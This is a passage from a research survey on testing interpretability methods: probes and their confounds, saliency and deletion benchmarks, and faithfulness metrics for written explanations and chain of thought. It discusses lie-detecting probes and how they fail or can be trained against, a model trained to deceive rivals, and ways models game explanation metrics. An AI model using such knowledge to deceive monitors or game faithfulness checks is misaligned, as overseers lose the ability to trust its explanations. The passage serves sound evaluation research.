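A probe's training data can make it impossible to say what the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. If the training data contain only conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are the same in every example, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer add up to 1.

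On a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth, while a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second score shows that the truth was still recoverable, although the first could suggest that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may simply read a retained copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit outright.

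### A probe that beats the text classifiers

Sometimes the probe withstands misleading wording much better than the text classifiers do. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. They compared the probes with three text classifiers trained on the same 1,600 requests. One counted words and word pairs, another also counted short runs of characters (character n-grams), and the third used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate pretrained language model.

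The hardest test consisted of 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of the three questions. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request already includes the number. On the question targeted by the misleading wording, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right for 79.09% of requests, and the text classifiers for 61.82–62.27%. The probe answered all three questions correctly for 60.45% of requests, compared with 35.91–38.64% for the text classifiers. On ordinary requests, its lead over the best text classifier was only 8 points, 94.02% against 85.98%.

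With the misleading requests, the probe's lead over the text classifiers grew to almost 22 points. If the probe had relied on the same cues as the classifiers, those requests should have lowered its score as much as theirs. The result is therefore good evidence that the activations make something accessible that those classifiers couldn't extract from the text. Choo and colleagues found similar results for three other models.

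The margin is weaker evidence of what that something is. The probe's accuracy on all three questions also fell by about 34 points, so it may have been partly misled too. The request contains everything needed to choose the label, so a large language model fine-tuned on the same 1,600 examples might match the probe without seeing the activations. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out every stylistic shortcut. They also didn't test whether a model uses this information when it selects a tool.

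### The strongest classifier from surface differences

Since beating a weak text classifier proves little, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires contamination probes to face the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the two sets. Braun's version combines four kinds of features:

- the average of the vectors that the model assigns to the tokens before its first layer
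- runs of three to five characters
- simple statistics such as length and the share of digits
- how probable the text is according to a second language model that has not trained on it

The last of these makes the control especially strict. Contamination detectors often rely on the probability a model assigns to a text. Any signal they could get this way from a model that wasn't trained on the text must come from the text itself.

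This control revealed a flaw in a popular benchmark, WikiMIA, whose seen texts predate the model's training cutoff and whose unseen texts were written after it. The classifier told them apart with a balanced accuracy of about 86% without using the model under test. It scored only 49–52% on two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, where the seen and held-out documents come from the same distribution. An earlier activation probe by Liu and colleagues showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data.

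Braun also found that subtracting the control classifier's accuracy from the probe's can produce false alarms. In simulations without contamination, a test based on this difference raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the control had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more features to fit from the same number of examples, the control's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better.

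To avoid this, Braun compares the probe's accuracies $A_\ell$ at different layers $\ell$, using weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero. The control's accuracy $B$ is the same for every layer, so it drops out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell.$$

Braun then tests whether the two sets become easier to separate deeper in the network. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect with depth, so Braun estimates that effect from texts the model has not seen and subtracts it.

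The fairest test used a model whose developers had added 7 or 50 copies of randomly chosen benchmark questions to its training data. Random selection leaves no systematic difference in wording, and the control scored 51–52%. In four comparisons, the probe found no reliable sign of contamination. One comparison initially seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for uncertainty in the depth correction. The test covered only one benchmark and one model, and the method may miss weak signals.

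### Detecting lies without explaining them

For detection alone, a probe can rely on surface wording as long as it catches lies. Slurs, for example, are a legitimate signal for a probe that detects toxic messages. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several tasks on which probes match or beat monitors that read only the text, such as predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer will be safe. Running a probe can also take little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

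The reply holds only if the cues in the test data also accompany lies in deployment. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained six kinds of probe on standard data and tested them on four kinds of lie, including a model's denial that it knew how to do something hazardous. The probes' average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, no better than guessing, while probes trained and tested within each dataset averaged 0.93. A monitor can therefore detect one kind of lie very well and fail on another. The cues can also disappear if people learn to avoid them, or if a developer trains the model against the monitor. If a text classifier catches the same lies, the probe is worth using only if it is cheaper or faster to run.

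Claims about what a model believes need much stronger evidence than a probe that beats a good text classifier. Such a probe might still track how likely or coherent a statement is, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes about its own truth probes. The labels may also be wrong for the purpose. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) detected "deceptive" arguments with over 90% accuracy, but they had obtained the arguments by asking models to argue for wrong answers, which they acknowledge may not be true deception. Their probe could still be useful for flagging bad arguments.

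Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives before anyone trains a probe. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the target, much as Goyal and colleagues did with paired photographs. This removes only the cues that the dataset's designers thought of, so von Klinski and colleagues call for a deliberate search for others.

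## Input highlighting: hidden labels and unnatural deletions

An attribution method explains one output of a network by scoring how much each word or pixel of the input contributed to it. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. For text, they often highlight the highest-scoring words and treat those words as the explanation. The usual test is to delete the highlighted parts and see how the output changes. But text with words deleted is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the change may have little to do with which words are missing.

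Many attribution methods rely on the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one nudges a single pixel. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, starts from a neutral input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

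$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, run the network on many partly deleted copies of the input and compute the scores from its outputs, so they need no gradients.

### Scores that add up

Integrated gradients obeys the completeness rule for attributions, under which the scores add up to the change in output:

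$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives a blank text 0.1. The words' scores must then sum to the difference, 0.8. A method that always assigns the whole difference to the first word and zero to the rest satisfies this rule for every text and every network, but it doesn't show which words mattered.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists completeness alongside other axioms. One is linearity, which requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The first-word strategy also passes this axiom, because differences in output combine with the same weights. It fails the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input that has no effect on the function.

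Even a method that satisfies all three can mislead. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) consider the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the neutral input. Integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero. The scores add up correctly, since the output is 0 at both points, but changing either input alone to 0 would raise the output to 1. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, for moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The axioms therefore can't guarantee success. They also found that, for a well-defined question, simply running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

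### Maps that ignore the network

Some published methods depend on the network almost as little as the first-word strategy does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. Maps of plain gradients changed, as they should if they reflect what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that doesn't use the network.

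The signs of the integrated gradients scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and warned that an analyst could easily mistake the resulting maps for legitimate ones.

A trivial strategy can also score well on the randomization test. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a method that drew fresh random noise each time would look ideally sensitive to the weights. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) discuss this objection and two others in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It matters in practice because gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother ones. The second objection is that some comparisons take absolute values, which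 hides changes of sign. The third is that if only the top layers are random, the lower ones still pass on much of the original signal, so even a faithful map might change little.

They propose two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the input to reduce the noise. This narrowed the largest gap between methods only a little, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network. The other randomizes every layer and measures the relative rise in the map's entropy $\xi$, a measure of how spread out its scores are:

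$$\frac{\xi(\text{map of random network}) - \xi(\text{map of trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of trained network})}$$

Either version can expose a method that ignores the weights, but a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

### Measuring the effect of deletion

Deletion tests address that question more directly. Let $f(\hat{y} \mid x)$ be the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted label $\hat{y}$ for the text $x$. Let $e$ be the highlighted words and $x \setminus e$ the rest. ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses two scores:

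$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid e) - f(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence, and sufficiency is high if those words alone preserve it. (ERASER originally defined sufficiency with the opposite sign; here, higher is better.) Suppose a model is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, 0.4 confident without the highlighted words and 0.6 confident with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3 and sufficiency is −0.1. Their sum, 0.2, equals the confidence on the highlighted words minus the confidence on the rest, so it cannot exceed 1.

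For images, researchers usually delete pixels step by step, starting with the most important, and add up the outputs. With $d$ pixels in all,

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ with the top } i \text{ pixels replaced})$$

$$\text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ with all but the top } i \text{ pixels replaced})$$

With a good ranking of the pixels, the output falls quickly as pixels are deleted, which gives a low Deletion score, and rises quickly as they are added to an empty image, which gives a high Insertion score.

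### Models that recognize mutilated text

All these scores depend on how the model handles inputs that no user would submit. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* by building a wrapper around an existing classifier. They trained a second model, the case detector, to recognize whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words or has had them removed. For the last two types of text, the detector also predicts the label the classifier gave the full text, so with two labels there are five cases.

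The wrapper passes intact texts to the original classifier, so predictions and highlights for normal inputs stay the same. It reports a confidence of 1 in the label when it detects highlighted words alone, and 0 when it detects the text left after removing them. The table gives the results for film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted.

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: with wrapper | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: with wrapper |
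|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. On average, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 and sufficiency by 0.05. Sufficiency had less room to rise because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident given only the highlighted words. It was also 77.7% confident without them, which left plenty of room to inflate comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the average gains were 0.63 for comprehensiveness and 0.20 for sufficiency, and LIME's two scores summed to 1.00, the maximum.

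People use highlights to learn how a model processes ordinary reviews. The wrapped model processes those exactly as before, so its scores rose without its highlights revealing any more about this. The scores are arguably correct in a narrower sense, since deleting the highlighted words does destroy the wrapped model's confidence. The trick was also easy to carry out, since the case detector was right 85% of the time on film reviews even when the highlighted words were random.

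### Retraining after deletion

A network can lose accuracy on damaged inputs even if nobody designed it to. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, so without a random baseline, a deletion test would have given the impression that the randomly chosen pixels were crucial. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and most of the original fall happened because the damaged images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

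ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes each method's top-scoring pixels from all training and test images, then trains new networks from scratch. A method scores better the more accuracy falls. The two baselines delete random pixels or the edges found by a simple filter. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random deletion on three datasets, at every share of pixels deleted. These three methods also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, far outperformed both baselines.

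Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR is unfair to the weaker methods. It deletes pixels from the highest score down, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. These pixels may count as evidence for another class but still show part of the object, and a retrained network can learn to use them. In their example, deleting 90% of the pixels this way left traces of the bird the network was supposed to recognize. Consistent with this explanation, the three weak methods did slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which removes the signs.

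As an alternative, Cai and colleagues keep the top-scoring pixels, delete the rest and retrain only the network's last layer. Integrated gradients beat random selection on three small datasets and one ImageNet network, but the two were almost indistinguishable on SwinT, an image transformer. Cai and colleagues cite in the test's favour that it usually ranks integrated gradients above simpler methods, as theory predicts. Because they judged the test partly by its agreement with the theory, its results are weaker evidence for that theory.

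ROAR can also reward methods for the shape of what they delete. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither of which used a network. A retrained classifier reached 70.99% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.15% when they formed a single random rectangle. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can hide an entire feature.

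Blurring a saliency map makes the deleted areas more compact, but it can't add information about the network because the blur uses only the map. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to delete whole objects, so part of these methods' lead over deleting random pixels may come from the shape of the deleted areas. Deleting random rectangles instead of random pixels would have been a stronger baseline.

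### Choosing the replacement value

Deleting a pixel always means replacing its value, since a pixel must have some value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of replacement value can decide which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose a model takes two pixels and outputs $f = x_1 + 3x_2$. For an image with $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 9. If the replacement value is zero, deleting the first pixel lowers the output to 3 and deleting the second lowers it to 6, so the best ranking puts the first pixel on top. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives scores of 6 and 3, which is the right order, while the gradients alone, 1 and 3, give the wrong one.

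Now suppose that "deleting" a pixel means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. The expected change in output is half the pixel's weight, whatever value the pixel had. The ideal order now depends only on the weights, which plain gradients provide, but neither method's faithfulness to the model has changed.

Picard and colleagues found the same instability in a real network. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet classifier, and the ranking by Deletion varied greatly with the replacement value. Rankings by Insertion were steadier, but this was because Insertion favoured methods that quickly made the image look normal again. It did so because it starts from an empty image, and on average 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data.

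No standard replacement value solved the problem. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and for most of them the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image for each network that brings the activations just before its last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural than the standard values did. Researchers who patch activations inside a network face a similar choice of replacement value.

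### Labels hidden in the highlights

Some systems avoid deletion tests by building the highlighting into the model. An extractor selects a few words, and a classifier sees only those. The highlights may still not be a faithful explanation, because the extractor reads the whole text. If the two parts train together, the extractor can learn to predict the label itself and encode it in what it selects. For example, it might highlight a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The classifier would then be right as often as the extractor, but the highlights wouldn't explain why a review was labeled positive or negative.

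Jethani and colleagues designed the EVAL-X metrics to detect such codes. They train a separate evaluator on texts with randomly deleted words, then test whether it can predict the label from the highlights alone. An evaluator that never learned the code should predict badly when the only highlight is a comma.

Hsia and colleagues passed this test by encoding the classifier's predicted label in words that the evaluator already associates with that label. They highlighted the words in the review that are most typical of the label in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews, which is within their cutoff of a 10% drop. With 100 words, the gap almost disappeared. Anyone with access to the evaluator needs to highlight only one word, which can be any word in the text for which the evaluator gives the desired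 label.

This method would highlight the same words for any classifier that gave the same label, so its highlights can't show how a particular classifier reached its answer. Highlighting "wonderful" in a positive review looks reasonable, and the classifier may have relied on that word, but the method would highlight it even if the classifier hadn't.

In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), Azzolin, Teso and colleagues found the same problem in self-explaining graph networks, which classify sets of connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. In their simplest example, the network must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node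 otherwise. The classifier can then get the answer from the highlighted node's colour alone. Azzolin and colleagues proved that such solutions can achieve the best possible accuracy in five published designs.

They then trained three designs to give such explanations on purpose, and checked how often standard faithfulness metrics rejected the explanations. On the coloured graphs, a metric that randomly deletes connections outside the explanation rejected only 0–11% of them, because the answer depends on nodes, not connections. Another common check, which deletes everything except the explanation, can't catch the green node. The remaining graph has no red or blue nodes, so it counts as a tie, and the extractor highlights green for ties too.

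Their replacement, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), tries many graphs between these extremes. For a graph $G$ with explanation $R$, it keeps $R$, adds back different parts of the rest and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $e$ is the extractor, $g$ is the classifier, and $d$ measures the difference between predictions. If the explanation were sufficient, no $G'$ would change the prediction. But keeping the green node and all the blue nodes while deleting enough red ones flips the prediction, so the explanation is not sufficient.

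With 50 altered graphs per explanation, EST rejected 48–49% of the false explanations on the coloured graphs, 94–97% on a dataset of molecules and 100% on handwritten digits converted to graphs. Testing more altered graphs raised the rate on hard cases to about 65%. EST also caught false explanations that arose in ordinary training. One network classified the digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations.

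EST may also reject good explanations, because some of the altered graphs are unnatural, and that alone can change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer false explanations. More seriously, EST can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation that also contains everything relevant. Highlighting the entire graph earns a perfect score, because nothing remains to add or remove. One network in their study highlighted the entire graph for film-review sentences after ordinary training, and EST rejected none of its explanations.

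## Written explanations: repeating the whole input

Language models can explain an answer in sentences, which can describe how a word mattered or include background knowledge that isn't in the input. Deletion tests don't work on these explanations because the words in them don't correspond one to one to words in the input. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the explanation changes to match.

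### The Counterfactual Test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Counterfactual Test, which inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word evidently influenced it, so the new explanation should mention the word. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered that the premise neither proves nor contradicts the hypothesis. When the hypothesis was changed to say "a blue suit", the model switched its answer to "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

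Let $I_i$ be 1 if insertion $i$ changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i$ be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

(Atanasova and colleagues reported the share that the explanations leave out; here, higher is better.) They tested small models trained to give both an answer and an explanation. When they inserted random adjectives and adverbs, the explanation left out the inserted word in 54–84% of the cases where that word changed the answer. They also read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so searching for the exact word was adequate for these models. However, an inserted word might change the answer by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input, and an explanation that cites only that other part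 would be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues assumed this is rare and left it for others to test.

### Copying the input

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating its input word for word. The copy always contains the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered.

Models can adopt this strategy without anyone intending it. Siegel and colleagues prompted Llama 2 models with examples of explanations written by people. In ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions with five options, the human explanations are long because they justify the right option and refute the wrong ones. The largest model's explanations mentioned 76% of the influential words on ECQA, compared with 71% on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations, and 30% on ComVE, where the task is to find the sentence that violates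 common sense. But the ECQA explanations often repeated large parts of the question, and they mentioned uninfluential words almost as often as influential ones, so their higher score is weak evidence that they were more faithful.

To correct for this, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) computes the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a word and how much the word shifted the model's answer probabilities. The size of the shift is

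$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each answer before and after the insertion. The original test counts a shift from 49% to 51% as influence if it changes the top answer, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49% that doesn't. On the CCT, the same model scored 0.411 on e-SNLI, 0.172 on ComVE and only 0.083 on ECQA, which fell from first place to last.

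### When is a metric gameable?

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a 2025 follow-up by Siegel, Heess and colleagues, turned the objection to copying into a definition. A metric is α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though its mentions are statistically independent of influence, meaning that knowing whether an explanation mentions a word doesn't help one guess whether the word mattered. The score is the expected score with unlimited data, so lucky results on small samples don't count.

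The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, the worst possible result. The proof combines a classifier that guesses at random with explanations that copy the input. A highly accurate model could use the same trick, because explanations that copy the input mention every word regardless of what the model predicts.

The CCT is at most 0-gameable, and so is a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which correlates $E$ with the yes-or-no influence $I$ and so doesn't need answer probabilities. The numerator of a correlation is the covariance:

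$$\text{Cov}(E,I) = \mathbb{E}[EI] - \mathbb{E}[E]\,\mathbb{E}[I]$$

If mentions and influence are independent, the first term equals the second and the correlation is zero. This requires the mentions to vary, but a pure copier always mentions everything, so the denominator is also zero and the correlation is undefined.

The third metric, F-AUROC, treats the explanation as a classifier that predicts which words were influential. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influential words the explanation mentions, which is the original test's score. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other words it mentions. The researcher asks the model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots the two rates for each length. F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains these points and the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1,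 1).

If mentions are independent of influence, the explanations mention influential and uninfluential words equally often. Every point lies on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the area is 0.5. F-AUROC is therefore at most 0.5-gameable, which is the best possible guarantee because no model can score below 0.5. In a small sample, chance can only raise the score, because points above the diagonal add area but points below it don't subtract any.

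### A worked example

Suppose a researcher inserts 1,000 words, one at a time, and 50 of them change the model's answer. The table compares three ways of explaining the answers, each with a single length setting.

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT | F-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 100% | undefined | 0.50 |
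| Detailed | 40 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Brief | 20 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 40% | 0.34 | 0.68 |

With a single point, F-AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so the detailed explanations score (1 + 0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.70. The phi-CCT also depends on $k$, the number of influential words divided by the number of other words:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,\big(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR}\big)}}$$

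For the detailed explanations, $k$ = 50/950 ≈ 0.053, which gives about 0.18.

The Counterfactual Test ranks the copier first. The other two metrics reject the copier, but their rankings of the rest differ. The phi-CCT is much higher for the brief explanations because influential words are rare. Although the detailed explanations mention twice as many influential words, 380 of the 420 words they mention are false positives. If 500 of the 1,000 insertions had changed the answer, and the explanations had mentioned influential and other words at the same rates as before, the phi-CCT would have been 0.41 for the detailed explanations and 0.43 for the brief ones. A large difference in phi-CCT can therefore depend on which words the researcher happened to insert.

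### Seventy-five models

In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues applied these metrics to 75 models from 13 families. The open models had 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The team inserted 20,000 words per dataset, using a language model to keep only the most natural-sounding 5% of candidates. Across all settings, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test explained only 9%. Answer probabilities therefore add little to the overall score, but the original test measures something quite different from the CCT.

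Larger models within a family had higher F-AUROC than smaller ones, and every metric rose with task accuracy. F-AUROC was most strongly associated with accuracy. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to F-AUROC being less sensitive than the other metrics to explanation length and the share of influential words.

That sensitivity appeared in their data. Qwen 2.5 72B had higher CCT and phi-CCT scores when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of the insertions changed the model's answer. Length also complicated the comparison between instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) and pretrained models that imitated human explanations. By phi-CCT, the instruction-tuned models seemed more faithful on ECQA and the pretrained ones on e-SNLI. The human explanations are longer than the instruction-tuned models'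 on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI, so the group with shorter explanations scored higher on both datasets. At a given model size, the two groups often just made different trade-offs between mentioning too much and too little.

### Rewarding silence

If editing the input rarely changes the model's answer, explanations that never mention what was edited can also score well. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the tests to photographs by removing an object, such as a backpack, and checking whether the model's explanations mention it. Its yes-or-no score divides by all examples, not just those where the answer changed, so an example counts against the model only if the answer changes and the explanations omit the object.

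Eight models averaged between 0.895 and 0.951 on the yes-or-no score, depending on the dataset and on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. In one check on 500 photographs, removing the object changed a model's answer 9.4% of the time, so explanations that never mentioned the object would have scored about 0.91. The correlational version separated the two orders much more clearly. On one dataset, it averaged 0.264 for explanations given after the answer and 0.129 for those given before it, compared with 0.949 and 0.895 on the yes-or-no score.

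Training a model on the metric strengthens the incentive to copy the whole input or mention none of it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for explanations that mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions were influential, so always mentioning the insertion and never mentioning it both earn an average reward of 0.5. If only 5% had been influential, never mentioning the insertion would have earned 0.95.

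For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3 8B. Cheah and colleagues looked for signs of cheating and found no significant increase in copying when the models correctly mentioned an insertion. But the explanations became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion.

It is less clear what the models learned. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential only once, before training, and didn't measure how far the models' answers drifted afterwards. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers that moved towards the old labels. When they trained Llama on random words and tested it on hints, it scored 0.178, which suggests it had learned more than a fixed phrase to repeat. Qwen showed no such transfer.

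### Accuracy as a confound

Other tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed comparing the answers a model gives with and without written reasoning. They argued that if the answers are the same, the model didn't need the reasoning and may have produced it to justify an answer it would have given anyway. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of questions on which the answers agree. In one family of models, the score was lowest at 13 billion parameters and higher for both smaller and larger models.

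*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found that some small models score high because they tend to choose the same letter whatever the question, so their two answers agree even if they can't solve the problem. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the score by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. With the correction, more accurate models had higher unfaithfulness scores, and accuracy explained 74% of the variance in unfaithfulness, up from 2.5%.

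Some link with accuracy is unavoidable, since a model that is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning must give the same answer on at least 90% of questions. The correction strengthens this link. With four options, a model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning every time and keeps the same letter after every shuffle, so its corrected score is 1/1 = 1. A perfect model also gives the same answer with and without reasoning every time, but the right answer keeps its letter after only about a quarter of shuffles, so the model's corrected score is about 1/0.25 = 4. The 74% is therefore good evidence against the corrected score, but it doesn't show that accurate models have less faithful reasoning, a conclusion Bentham and colleagues also reject.

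Later work found that other measures need not track accuracy. *RFEval* (2026) gives models flawed reasoning and tests whether their answers remain consistent with what they write. This consistency score had a correlation of 0.09 with accuracy after controlling for model and task (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). The score in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) had no consistent association with correctness either, but its component for the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer on every dataset and model, with rank correlations of 0.33–0.80. A score that is not confounded by accuracy may therefore still be confounded by uncertainty.

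The problem also affects attempts to identify individual unfaithful explanations. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared several metrics with human judgements of about 1,300 chains of thought. Annotators had marked 340 as unfaithful, and 69% of these led to wrong answers. Predicting "unfaithful" whenever the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696. A standard metric that removes reasoning steps and measures how much the answer's probability changes scored 0.349, worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover when a step is missing, which makes its reasoning look unnecessary. Even with its direction reversed, the metric scored only 0.651.

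A language model that read the question and the reasoning, without the correct answer, did better, with an AUROC of 0.782. It scored 0.830 among correct answers and 0.679 among wrong ones, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. No automatic metric was distinguishable from chance among the wrong answers. The annotators could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced their judgements, so the 69% may not hold outside this benchmark.

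### What mention-based tests miss

Siegel and colleagues list several gaps that F-AUROC shares with the original test. The inserted words are only adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained on the metric could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one changes little, so the test counts the second reason as irrelevant even if the model relied on both. The search for the inserted word misses synonyms, and it counts "this word is irrelevant" as a mention. An incoherent explanation can also get a perfect score if it contains the right words.

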